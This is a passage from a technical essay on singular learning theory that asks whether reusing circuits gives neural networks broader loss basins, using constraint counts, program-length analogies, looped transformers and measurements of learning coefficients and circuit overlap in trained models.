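For larger tanh networks, Watanabe proves an upper bound. With 100 inputs, 10,000 units and 100 outputs, the coefficient for silence is at most 13,737. This gives an effective count of at most about 27,500 for 2 million weights, or less than 3 per unit, although each unit has 200 weights. If training could change only the outgoing weights, the coefficient would be 500,000, because the units could no longer avoid most of the constraints by shrinking their incoming weights. So in networks with ReLU or tanh units, sharing can free most of the parameters in an abandoned copy, and the linear examples overstate how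 much leftovers narrow the basin.

### The steepness of shared weights

An error in one price on the shared list makes ten answers wrong, so the loss has ten times as much curvature along that weight as along a price in a private copy. The width of the low-loss region is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, so the region is about 3.2 times narrower along each of the 100 shared prices. Over all 100 directions, this divides its volume by $10^{50}$.

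But sharing also frees 810 directions, each of which multiplies the volume by 10 at a tolerance of 0.01, for a total factor of $10^{810}$. In natural logarithms, the freed directions add about 1,865 nats, while steepness removes about 115. Steepness would cancel the gain only if the tolerance were as loose as 0.75, at which point the network would hardly have to perform its task.

The network can avoid much of even this narrowing by moving along its valley. It can multiply the shared price weights by $\sqrt{10}$ and divide the ten routing weights by the same number without changing its answers. Each price weight is then only as steep as in a private copy. The routing weights become ten times steeper, but they account for only nine constrained directions. The penalty therefore falls from a factor of $10^{50}$ to about $10^{4.5}$, provided that the price weights can grow by $\sqrt{10}$.

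Steepness matters more when routing weights add back most of the constraints that sharing removes. For example, ten tasks might share a circuit of 1,000 parameters, with each task needing 890 routing weights. The shared design has 9,900 constraints and ten separate copies have 10,000, so the shared design would be broader if only the number of constraints mattered. At a tolerance of 0.01, the 100 freed directions multiply the volume by $10^{100}$. But the loss is ten times steeper in the 1,000 shared parameters, which divides the volume by $10^{500}$. The shared design's volume is therefore smaller by a factor of $10^{400}$, and it becomes larger only at tolerances below $10^{-10}$.

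Here the learning coefficient correctly describes a limit that can't be reached. In the comments on Hebbar's post, Lucius Bushnaq warned about steepness because of this problem.

Measurements on trained models support the idea that widely used weights are the steep ones. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They estimated the curvature of each weight matrix from the activations entering it and the gradients passed back to it, averaged over about 20 million tokens of training data. At the input to one late layer, the steepest tenth of the directions responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text than to passages the model could recite word for word.

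The proposed explanation is that curvature is averaged over the dataset. Weights that serve many inputs curve the loss moderately on all of them, so their curvature remains in the average. A memorized passage can have very high curvature, but the direction differs for each passage, so the curvature in each of those directions is low when averaged over the whole dataset.

### Results that several circuits read

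The count $p+Tr$ also assumes that a shared circuit constrains the same $p$ parameters as a private copy would, but a private copy only has to compute correctly what its own task needs.

Suppose ten tasks each add a fixed digit to an input digit, with the first adding 0, the second adding 1, and so on up to 9. If a lookup table uses one parameter per sum, each task's private table needs 10 entries, so the ten tables have 100 constraints. A shared table of single-digit sums also needs 100 entries, plus routing weights for the tasks. Sharing therefore adds constraints and narrows the basin. If every task had needed all 100 sums, private tables would have had 1,000 constraints and sharing would have saved nearly 900. The benefit of sharing depends on how much the tasks' requirements overlap, and tasks that do the same kind of computation may overlap little.

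Bushnaq and colleagues analyze the general case with two modules, where the second reads some activations $v_1,\dots,v_m$ inside the first. A change to the first module's weights might leave its own outputs alone but alter one of these activations, which can spoil the second module's work. To rule this out, they add a penalty for each activation that the second module reads:

$$L_{1,C}(\theta_1)=L_1(\theta_1)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_x\bigl(v_i(\theta_1^*,x)-v_i(\theta_1,x)\bigr)^2,$$

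where $L_1$ is the first module's part of the behavioral loss and $\theta_1^*$ its original parameters. They call this the *constrained loss*. Its learning coefficient is higher than that of $L_1$ alone, unless the outputs already pin down everything that the second module reads. With the connecting weights held fixed, the effective count for the whole network is twice the sum of the coefficients of $L_{1,C}$ and the second module's loss.

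Many other circuits read from a shared circuit, so it may have many such penalties, but not all of them add new constraints. In the price-list network, all ten tasks use the same total, so once the total has to be right for one task, the other nine add no constraints on the price list. Reuse constrains a circuit more when tasks also use its intermediate results. If one task uses only the difference between two of the circuit's numbers, the circuit can raise both by the same amount without affecting that task. It can no longer do so if a second task uses one of the numbers directly.

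The strength of a connection matters as well. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that reading an activation through a weight $w$ removes a fraction

$$1-2\,\frac{\log w}{\log\epsilon}$$

of the free directions that a connection of strength 1 would remove. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a weight of 0.1 removes half as many and a weight of 0.01 removes none. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore cost as much as one of strength 1. The estimate treats the constraints as independent, which they say is rarely quite true, so they offer it only as a starting guess.

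Holding the connecting weights fixed ignores changes to the price list that those weights could cancel. A private copy of the list could hold its prices in cents instead of dollars, as long as its task divided the total by 100. Ten private copies allow ten such choices, but a shared list allows only one, because all ten tasks have to make the same correction.

This loss grows quickly when a circuit passes on several numbers. If it produces $m$ independent numbers, and the last step of the circuit and the first step of its readers are both linear, then any invertible mixture of the $m$ numbers would do as well. That gives each private copy $m^2$ free directions, while a shared circuit has $m^2$ in total. If the circuit has $P$ otherwise constrained parameters, sharing it among $T$ tasks saves

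$$(T-1)(P-m^2)$$

constraints instead of $(T-1)P$. For the price list, $P=100$ and $m=1$, which gives 891. Subtracting the 81 constraints that silence the spare slots leaves 810, the difference between 1,000 and 190. A circuit with 1,000 parameters that passes on 30 numbers does much worse. Sharing it among ten tasks saves 900 constraints, where the simpler formula would promise 9,000. As with $r$ in the original count, the argument favors circuits that do a lot of work and hand over a short answer.

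Bushnaq and colleagues argue from their analysis that *modular* networks, whose parts interact little, tend to have broader basins, all else being equal. They acknowledge that freedom in the connecting weights could upset this tendency, but know of no compelling reason why less modular networks should have an advantage. The constraint counts give one, because the ten copies are perfectly separate modules yet have far more constraints than the design in which all ten tasks depend on the same slot. Separating the parts preserves the free directions inside each one, but the network may need many more parts to do the same job.

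### Circuits for rare inputs

At any realistic tolerance, how much an input constrains the parameters depends heavily on its frequency in the data, although as the tolerance goes to zero, an input that makes up a millionth of the data constrains them as surely as one that makes up half of it.

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of inputs use a certain circuit, and that changing one of its weights by $\Delta$ raises the loss on those inputs by $\Delta^2$. The average loss then rises by $q\Delta^2$, so the weight can move by $\sqrt{\epsilon/q}$ before the loss exceeds the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.0001 this gives:

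| Share of inputs that use the circuit | Largest change to one of its weights |
|---|---|
| All | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

If weights normally range over about 1, those in the last two rows are free in practice. This matches the threshold that Bushnaq and colleagues use for small activations, since an activation that equals 1 on a fraction $q$ of inputs and 0 on the rest has a typical size of $\sqrt q$. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples, the tolerance is about $1/n$, so something that occurs once in the training set is just frequent enough to begin constraining the weights.

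This weakens the case for sharing on rare inputs, which a network might otherwise memorize. Suppose a rare kind of input could either reuse an existing circuit of 1,000 parameters through 100 routing weights or have its own copy of the circuit. As the loss tolerance approaches zero, sharing saves 900 constraints. But if the input turns up once in 10,000 cases and the tolerance is 0.0001, a separate copy barely narrows the basin, so sharing saves almost nothing. If the input turns up once in 100 cases, sharing still broadens the basin, but the logarithm of the gain in volume is half what it would be for a circuit in constant use.

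Rarely used circuits have little effect on the basin's width only when there are few of them. A hundred circuits that each serve one input in 10,000 together serve 1% of all inputs. Scrambling all of them could raise the loss by 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. A network that memorized every case separately would therefore still have a narrower basin, even though each case contributed little. The basin stays broad when a shared circuit handles most of the data and only a modest number of exceptions are stored separately.

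Measurements of the learning coefficient can also miss rare patterns. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, break a distribution of text down into patterns, which they call modes, ranked by size. Under assumptions about how weakly a model's gradients respond to the smallest modes, they prove that the usual estimate of the coefficient is insensitive to modes below a certain threshold. The estimate instead measures the geometry of a simplified dataset that leaves those modes out. The inverse temperature, a setting of the sampling method, determines the threshold. The estimate could therefore miss a circuit that handles only patterns below it.

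In the language model that Merullo and colleagues studied, the flatter half of the directions at the same late layer responded 23% more strongly to recited passages than to ordinary text. Image classifiers showed a similar split. The researchers trained one on images of which 10% had random labels, which it could only memorize. At its last layer, the steepest tenth of the directions responded more than twice as strongly to the correctly labeled images as to the randomly labeled ones.

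Merullo and colleagues then edited the models to keep only the weight components with the most curvature. This suppressed recitation of memorized text, including passages nobody had singled out for removal. The edited models could still largely reason logically and answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant facts, but they got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory. Merullo and colleagues suggest that these last two abilities depend more on specialized directions in the weights than on general-purpose mechanisms.

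Another possible explanation for arithmetic is that sums are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 involves a sum. An adder that handles every sum would have a thousandth of the curvature of an equally sensitive circuit in constant use, and an edit that keeps only steep components could easily remove it. If the model instead memorized a hundred equally common sums separately, each would have a hundred-thousandth of that curvature. Both the adder and the memorized sums would look flat next to the circuits for grammar, though only the adder is reused across sums. To distinguish them by curvature, we would need to compare the adder with other arithmetic circuits or measure curvature on sums alone.

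## Does sharing in a program become sharing in a network's weights?

The intuition that reuse should broaden a basin comes largely from computer programs. Suppose a program needs the same 1,000-bit routine in three places. Writing it out each time takes 3,000 bits. Writing it once as a subroutine and calling it three times, at 50 bits a call, takes 1,150. If every program must be 10,000 bits long, the remaining bits are padding and can vary freely, like the unused memory in the addition example. That leaves $2^{7{,}000}$ programs that repeat the routine and $2^{8{,}850}$ that call it, so a random choice of bits is $2^{1{,}850}$ times more likely to produce one that uses the subroutine.

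A function's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Switching to another standard programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian learning over all programs, and textbooks usually define it with a prior that explicitly favors short ones. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq points out that this explicit preference is unnecessary if all programs of one sufficient length are equally likely, because shorter programs can be padded to that length in more ways.

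In the version for networks that Lucius and colleagues discuss, parameter settings correspond to programs and the architecture corresponds to the computer. Bushnaq, who proposed this version, called the slides that presented it oversimplified. The analogy requires an architecture that can act like a computer with limited time and memory. For reuse to work as it does in programs, the network must be able to call a routine again, and the parameters this saves must be able to vary about as freely as padding in a program.

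### Which calls can a network make?

Every network reuses its weights across inputs, so one addition circuit can compute a different sum for each input. But an ordinary fully connected network needs two adders to compute two sums in the same input, because each weight multiplies only one activation per pass. The price-list network needed only one list because all ten tasks used the same total for the same basket. The tasks shared a result, whereas a program can call a subroutine with different arguments each time.

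Some architectures build in more sharing. A convolutional network slides a small filter across an image, so a 3-by-3 filter has nine weights even if it covers all 784 positions of a 28-by-28 image. A separate filter for each position would bring the total to 7,056 weights. The nine weights can't give different positions different filters, so there is no unshared solution whose volume we could compare with that of the shared one. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in a text, so one adder can handle sums at several positions at once.

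Calls that depend on one another are harder. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a program can look up Bob's mother and then use the same lookup routine to find her boss. A transformer's activations move through its layers in one direction. By the time it has identified the mother, the layers that stored the first fact are behind it, so later layers need their own copy of the facts. These are the numbers of copies needed for three uses of a routine:

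| When the network uses the routine | Fully connected network, one pass | Transformer, one pass | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On three separate inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At three positions in one text, independently | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Three times in sequence, each time on the last result | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, so it can reuse a routine on a later pass. A model that reasons in written steps can do the same, because the text it has written is fed back through all its layers.

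Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, calculate how much information the second copy adds. With 1,000 people and 17 relations between them, there are 17,000 facts of about 10 bits each, so one copy takes about 170,000 bits and two take 340,000. Memorizing the answers to all 289,000 two-step questions separately would take 2.9 million bits. So even a network that has to store the facts twice needs far fewer bits if it reuses each copy across questions.

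The researchers trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about fictional people. Earlier work had found that transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the amount a network of a given size can learn gives a clue to whether it stores one copy of the facts or two. When the networks had to answer directly, the amount they learned best fitted two copies. When they wrote out the intermediate answer, the results suggested a single copy. This evidence is indirect, and the networks trained on one-step questions stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter. The researchers also failed to find the intermediate answers in the networks' activations. But tests on withheld questions were consistent with the storage estimates. Without written steps, a network could use a fact in the second step only if it had seen the fact in that role during training.

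Looping removes this restriction, at least under favorable conditions. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (*Loop, Think, & Generalize*, 2026) trained transformers on 40,000 facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-step question. An eight-layer transformer never learned to combine those facts, however long it trained. It could often find the intermediate answer, but training had not required it to store the next fact in its later layers. A four-layer block run twice, which takes the same amount of computation, did learn to combine them.

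A network that can reuse a routine won't necessarily learn to do so in training. Kohli and colleagues used nearly seven two-step questions per fact. With two per fact, the looped transformer in *DiscoLoop* (2026) was still far from perfect on facts it had never had to combine. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) raised the number from two to four without improving accuracy on such facts. The size of the shared block also matters, since looped models with more layers generalized better and faster in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026).

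A looped network can also do different things on different passes. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes models that learned to follow a path for eight steps, some using eight loops and others six. A model with six loops can't take only one step per loop. The researchers read out its predictions after each loop and concluded that a model's algorithm can change from loop to loop, even though the weights are the same.

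### A routine needed at three depths

Suppose a circuit constrains 1,000 parameters and the network needs it three times in sequence. An ordinary feedforward network has to store three copies, which constrain 3,000 parameters. If each call takes 100 routing weights, a looped network can do the job with

$$1{,}000+3\times100=1{,}300.$$

The looped network could also store three copies and use a different one on each pass. It therefore has both a shared and an unshared solution, and the volume argument applies to the choice between them. The feedforward network has no solution with 1,300 constraints, so training couldn't reach one however strongly it favored larger volumes.

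The gap widens with the number of calls. A program that runs a routine 1,000 times is only a few bits longer than one that runs it three times, because only the loop counter changes. A feedforward network would need 1,000 copies of the routine, with a million constrained parameters in total. Kaarel, a participant in the discussion by Lucius and colleagues, argued in a comment that this makes networks more like circuits than programs. A function can have a short program but no small circuit, because a short program can run for a long time.

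Kaarel also doubted that padding works for circuits as it does for programs. Showing that it does would require a proof that choosing uniformly among circuits up to some size favors functions with small circuits. Kaarel knew of no such proof and thought the claim could be false without a careful setup.

### How does volume limit prediction error?

Bushnaq's main result in *From SLT to AIT* does not depend on any resemblance between networks and programs. It concerns a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over a network's parameters and predicts a series of labels. Pick any parameter setting $\theta^*$. Let $V(\theta^*,\epsilon)$ be the volume of the settings whose log-probabilities match those of $\theta^*$ to within $\epsilon$ bits on every possible input, and let $V_0$ be the volume of the whole prior. The number of bits needed to locate $\theta^*$ with this precision is

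$$C(\theta^*,\epsilon)=\log_2\frac{V_0}{V(\theta^*,\epsilon)}.$$

The probability that the learner gives to $n$ correct labels is an average over the whole prior. The matching settings make up a fraction $2^{-C}$ of the prior, and each gives the labels at least $2^{-n\epsilon}$ times the probability that $\theta^*$ does. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{learner's total error}\;\le\;\text{total error of }\theta^*+n\epsilon+C(\theta^*,\epsilon),$$

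where the error on a label is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, in bits. If some setting predicts well and is easy to locate, the learner must predict nearly as well. The bound holds for every choice of $\theta^*$ and $\epsilon$, so we can use the ones that make it tightest.

Unlike the usual results of singular learning theory, the bound does not require all inputs to come from one distribution, so it still holds if a classifier trained on outdoor photographs is given indoor ones. The drawback is that $V$ includes only settings that agree on every input. Bushnaq notes that ruling out inputs the learner will never see, such as extremely bright images, can tighten the bound.

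The three-depth example shows what reuse contributes. If each constrained parameter shifts the log-probabilities in proportion to its own change, then, with constants left out, $C$ is about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits per constrained parameter. For a million labels and the best choice of $\epsilon$, the bound gives:

| Network | Constrained parameters | Best $\epsilon$ | Extra error, total | Extra error per label |
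|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, one shared routine | 1,300 | 0.0019 | 13,700 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Feedforward, three copies | 3,000 | 0.0043 | 27,900 bits | 0.028 bits |

Each constrained parameter counts as 1 here but adds only 1/2 to the learning coefficient, because the coefficient describes a loss that grows with the square of a small parameter change, while log-probabilities shift in proportion to that change. Bushnaq leaves open whether $C$ follows a rule of this kind in real networks.

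These figures are upper limits on the error of a Bayesian learner. In the discussion by Lucius and colleagues, Dmitry Vaintrob objected that gradient descent may be unable to find the solutions such a learner weights most heavily.

### Can networks and programs stand in for each other?

To make the analogy precise, Bushnaq proposed two conjectures about a network architecture and a universal machine (a computer that can run any program) with limited time and memory.

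According to Conjecture 1, a learner that uses programs does nearly as well as one that uses the network. Its error exceeds that of any parameter setting by at most the bits needed to locate the setting plus the bits needed to describe the architecture to the machine. Conversely, according to Conjecture 2, the network learner's error exceeds that of any program by at most the program's length plus the bits needed to build the machine inside the network. Both conjectures allow for a small loss of precision. If both were true, switching between programs and networks would be much like switching programming languages, and subroutines would help networks about as much as they help programs.

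Bushnaq guesses that something like Conjecture 1 is true, because a computer can simulate a network to any precision. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a close relative without limits on time and memory. They construct one program that imitates a Bayesian learner. It picks a region of parameter space at random and narrows it down as it produces more data, fast enough that rounding changes the log-probability of the $t$-th item by at most $1/t^2$. However long the data run, these errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 2.4 bits. For independent data and models that meet the usual conditions of singular learning theory, it follows that

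$$-\log M\;\le\;nL+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{constant},$$

where $M$ is the probability that Solomonoff induction gives the data and $L$ is the average loss of the best parameters. The constant mainly pays for describing the model.

So a low learning coefficient guarantees that the data is also fairly simple for the universal learner. The reverse inequality doesn't hold, because a feedforward network may store three copies of a routine at different depths, all adding to $\lambda$, while the universal learner can use a program that stores the routine once.

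The reuse argument depends on Conjecture 2, which Bushnaq thinks is false for arbitrary architectures. The proof of the error bound counts any family of functions with adjustable parameters as a neural network, including polynomials. A polynomial can't run programs, and there is no reason for random polynomials to resemble random programs.

Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, and transformers that reason in written steps can simulate a bounded universal machine, so Bushnaq hoped Conjecture 2 would hold for them. The attempt to prove it for transformers ran into a problem with unused units. Suppose each bit of a program takes up one ReLU unit. Padding in a program takes no bits to specify, but a short program leaves many units idle, and keeping them off restricts their settings, as it did for the switched-off price lists. If a quarter of an idle unit's settings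 keep it off, specifying one of those settings takes two bits. For 9,000 idle units, that comes to 18,000 bits, even if the program is only 1,000 bits long.

A commenter suggested storing the program so that it fills every weight. Bushnaq agreed that this would suffice but thought it might be even harder.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows that networks can match programs in minimum size without matching them in volume. The theorem concerns looped transformers that store weights with fixed precision. If every nonzero weight has the smallest magnitude allowed, the minimum number needed to compute a function approaches $K/\log_2K$ as the function's Kolmogorov complexity $K$ grows. A million-bit program would need about 50,000 such weights, each accounting for about 20 bits, mostly through its location among the zeros. A subroutine that shortens the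 program therefore reduces the number of weights the network needs, and training with a penalty on large weights would favor the subroutine if training found the best solution.

But Musat also considers what happens if we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. If it grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. Musat concludes that random weights are unlikely to favor short programs as Solomonoff induction does, although the case with ever more nonzero weights remains open. (For networks without loops, Musat cites earlier work with more positive findings.)

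### Simple for whom?

Joar Skalse raised a more basic objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The theory proves that a Bayesian learner eventually favors solutions with low learning coefficients, but this explains good generalization only if those solutions are also simple in the ordinary sense. That depends on how the parameters map to functions. Polynomials can have redundant parameters too, yet Skalse would not expect a polynomial with 500,000 parameters to generalize well from 50,000 examples.

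Skalse's example is a learning machine with 15 parameters, whose formula can be reconstructed from the discussion under the post:

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4.$$

Skalse argued that this machine favors complicated polynomials, because many of their parameters can change without changing the function. Daniel Murfet replied that the zero function also leaves many parameters free, and was not sure which had the lower learning coefficient. If the data determine all five terms, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 5/2 for every polynomial, because each term contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero. The multiplicity is 11 for the zero function and 7 for $x^4$, which slightly favors the zero function.

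The general point survives, and Murfet agreed that some models give the zero function a higher coefficient than $x^2$. One parameter is enough:

$$f(x)=(1-w^3)\,x^2.$$

This function equals $x^2$ at $w=0$ and zero at $w=1$. If the inputs are scaled so that $x^4$ averages 1, the loss near $w=0$ grows as $w^6$, so $\lambda=1/6$. Near $w=1$ it grows as $9(w-1)^2$, so $\lambda=1/2$. At a tolerance of 0.000001, the region around $x^2$ is about 300 times as wide as the region around the zero function. If $w^3$ is replaced with a single parameter $v$, the machine can still represent exactly the same functions, but $\lambda=1/2$ at both points and the two regions are equally wide.

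Murfet replied that Kolmogorov complexity and the learning coefficient measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity is an absolute measure of how much information it takes to specify a function to a universal machine. The learning coefficient is relative to a model and measures how much more information it takes to refine parameters that are already almost right. Patrick Forré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, added that the theory does take the parametrization into account, which is why a strange parametrization leads to strange preferences.

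Murfet and Skalse came to agree on most of this. Murfet accepted that the theory shows how models with too many parameters *can* generalize, but not why neural networks in particular do. Skalse expected low coefficients to go with simplicity in neural networks, but said that this needs an argument about networks. Linking low coefficients to reuse needs one too, because widening the price-list network from 10 slots to 109 raised the lowest possible coefficient from 95 to 500, although the function and the shared list stayed the same.

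Program length isn't a perfectly neutral standard either. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any predictor we can run relies on some computable measure of description length, and so makes restrictive assumptions, as neural networks do.

A relative measure can still be useful. The codes in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* are shorter for solutions that take up more of a particular model's parameter space, so they measure simplicity in Murfet's sense. In Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, higher estimated coefficients generally went with lower compressibility. When the researchers compressed the models by storing weights less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

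### Programs with a geometry of their own

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, give programs a parameter space so that programs, too, have learning coefficients. In their setup, a universal machine runs a program but may misread an entry of its code each time it reads one. The parameters are the probabilities of the possible misreadings, and an ordinary program is the point where all of them are zero.

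Let $g_i(x)$ be the number of ways a single misreading of entry $i$ in a program makes the output on input $x$ wrong. Each entry of the loss's Hessian at that program is twice the average of $g_i(x)g_j(x)$ over the inputs, so these counts play the same role as the behavioral gradients. If misreading an entry of the program never affects the output, its count is zero on every input and the loss doesn't curve along it.

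This setup allows a direct test of the subroutine analogy. Suppose a program needs one crucial entry three times and any wrong reading spoils the output. For small misreading probabilities, which can't be negative, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the probability of an error:

| How the program stores the entry | Loss near the solution | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Once, read three times | $(3w)^2$ | 1/2 |
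| Three copies, each read once | $(w_1+w_2+w_3)^2$ | 3/2 |
| Three copies, with a majority vote | $(w_1w_2+w_1w_3+w_2w_3)^2$ | 3/4 |

The shared entry is nine times as steep as a single copy, but its coefficient is much lower, as expected from the reuse argument. Here the machine can read the same entry any number of times, which a feedforward network cannot do with its weights.

The last row is an example of error correction, which Murfet and Troiani show can keep the learning coefficient low. With a majority vote, one misreading doesn't change the result, so the loss rises only when two copies are wrong. The program stores three times as much as the version with a single entry, and all three copies would count in full toward program length, but its learning coefficient is only one and a half times as high, leaving aside the code that counts the votes.

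## What have measurements on trained networks shown?

Anyone can count the constraints in designs such as the price lists and noisy programs, but nobody knows in advance which circuits a trained network contains or which of its parameters are free, so researchers have to measure both. Each study below tests only part of the argument. Some test whether trained networks reuse circuits at all, or whether reuse is associated with a lower learning coefficient. Others test whether flat basins are associated with lost information, and whether training ends in the solutions with more free directions.

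### Do language models reuse circuits?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answers. They followed the influence of its *features*, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognizable. In some cases, the model used the same addition circuitry in very different contexts. Parts of this circuitry act as a lookup table. For example, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. The model has memorized this entry but can use it for both 16 + 29 and 36 + 59, so a memorized fact can be reused across inputs.

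The model also has some circuits that work in several languages and others that are specific to one. According to Anthropic, the proportion of its features shared between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. A lack of room for separate copies can't explain this difference, because the smaller model has less room.

If a model reuses its addition circuit, it should be able to add numbers however they are written. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* by giving 13 language models 2,000 sums and differences, either in digits or spelled out. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, the researchers defined the circuit as the 1% of units that contributed most to a model's answers. They measured the overlap between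 two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Overlap with the digit circuit averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian.

These overlaps mean that the English circuit shares about a quarter of its units with the circuit for digits, and the Spanish and Italian circuits share about an eighth to a seventh. Random sets of the same size would share 1%, so these models partly reuse the circuit for digits. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish, though the trend for Italian was not significant. When a spelled-out problem barely engaged the circuit for digits, the answer was almost always wrong. But de Varda and colleagues point out that they can tell only which units two formats engage, not what those units compute.

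Overlap can also be high without any shared subroutine. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five language models. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the fully connected parts of a transformer) as the units, and once with single neurons inside those blocks. Their main method gave very different pictures:

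| | Heads and blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between the circuits of different tasks | 0.56 | Near zero for most pairs |

Removing the attention heads and blocks that a model uses for addition hurts other tasks about as much as removing the ones those tasks use. In one model, the circuits for the six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. Two methods for finding the circuit behind the same task produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method also matters.

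The finer scale matters for the volume argument. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without sharing any weights, in which case the overlap doesn't reduce the number of constraints on the weights. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found in 2024 that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. Without a comparison with unrelated tasks, it is hard to know how much of this overlap reflects a shared algorithm.

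*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares the attention heads that represent a task across different prompts and tasks. On average, two ways of prompting a model for the same task shared 73% of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. That looks more like real reuse, although none of these studies measured how many parameters reuse leaves free.

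### Learning coefficients for rules and memorized facts

Researchers have measured learning coefficients mostly on *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around to 0 at $p$, as on a clock. With $p=7$, 5 + 4 gives 2. There are $p^2$ pairs of numbers to add, and the network trains on some of them. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a network can memorize the training answers, using unrelated parameters for many of the pairs, or it can represent the circular structure once and reuse it for every pair. Only a network that reuses the structure adds the remaining pairs correctly.

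Nobody can compute the volume of a basin with thousands of dimensions directly. The usual estimate of the learning coefficient, which Lau, Murfet and Wei introduced, relies on a random walk. Starting from the trained parameters $\theta^*$, it takes many small steps downhill on the loss, with noise added to each step and usually a weak pull back toward the start. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\overline{L}-L(\theta^*)\bigr),$$

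where $\overline{L}$ is the average loss during the walk, $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which is higher when there is less noise. In an ordinary bowl, each curved direction raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$ and each free direction leaves it unchanged. With 190 curved directions and $n\beta=100$, the loss rises by 0.95 and the estimate is 95, as it should be for the shared price list.

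In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the learning coefficient of networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons during a two-day hackathon. Earlier comparisons with theory had used networks of 2 and 12 neurons. For networks that had learned the rule for addition modulo $p$, the estimate grew in proportion to $p$. To study memorization, they trained the same architecture on random tables that had no rule to learn, except that the order of $a$ and $b$ didn't affect the answer. For these networks, the estimate grew roughly as $p^2$.

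One would expect this pattern from the reuse argument. A random table of this kind has 15 distinct pairs for $p=5$ and 325 for $p=25$, and the network has to store each answer separately. Over this range, the estimate matched the number of memorized pairs almost exactly, apart from a constant offset, so each additional pair added about two effective parameters. A network that has learned the rule mainly needs a place on the circle for each of the $p$ numbers.

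A network usually learns several versions of the rule, each of which wraps the numbers around the circle a different number of times. At the largest $p$, trained networks had between four and seven of these circuits, but the networks' estimates were all within about 10% of each other. The circuits in modular addition all compute the same answer, so some may be unnecessary at a loose enough tolerance, whereas each copy in the network with ten price lists served a different task and so constrained its own parameters. Panickssery and Vaintrob give a similar explanation, but add that several circuits together achieve a much lower loss than their separate contributions would suggest. They expect the number of circuits to stop mattering only at intermediate strengths of the penalty on large weights.

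### How reliable are the estimates?

The hackathon estimates differed from theory by a roughly constant factor of less than two. For networks that had learned the rule, the measured slope was about double the theoretical value for a single circuit, perhaps because the random walk explored solutions that keep two circuits working. An error of this size wouldn't hide the difference between the price-list designs, whose coefficients are 95 and 500, but it could easily hide the 10% reduction that sharing gives when ten tasks each need 800 routing weights to reach a circuit of 1,000 parameters. A constant error matters less when comparing two networks measured with the same settings.

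The estimates also require a well-trained network. Above $p=50$, the hackathon networks had converged less closely, and the estimates became noisier. On random tables, the quadratic fit worsened for larger $p$, which Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute to the networks being too small to memorize everything.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a larger set of measurements, on networks whose hidden units square their inputs. In the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the questions for $p=53$. The networks soon fitted their training data but began to answer new questions correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. The estimated coefficient rose and then fell while accuracy on new questions climbed, even though the estimate used only training data. Panickssery and Vaintrob had seen a similar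 pattern in a few runs.

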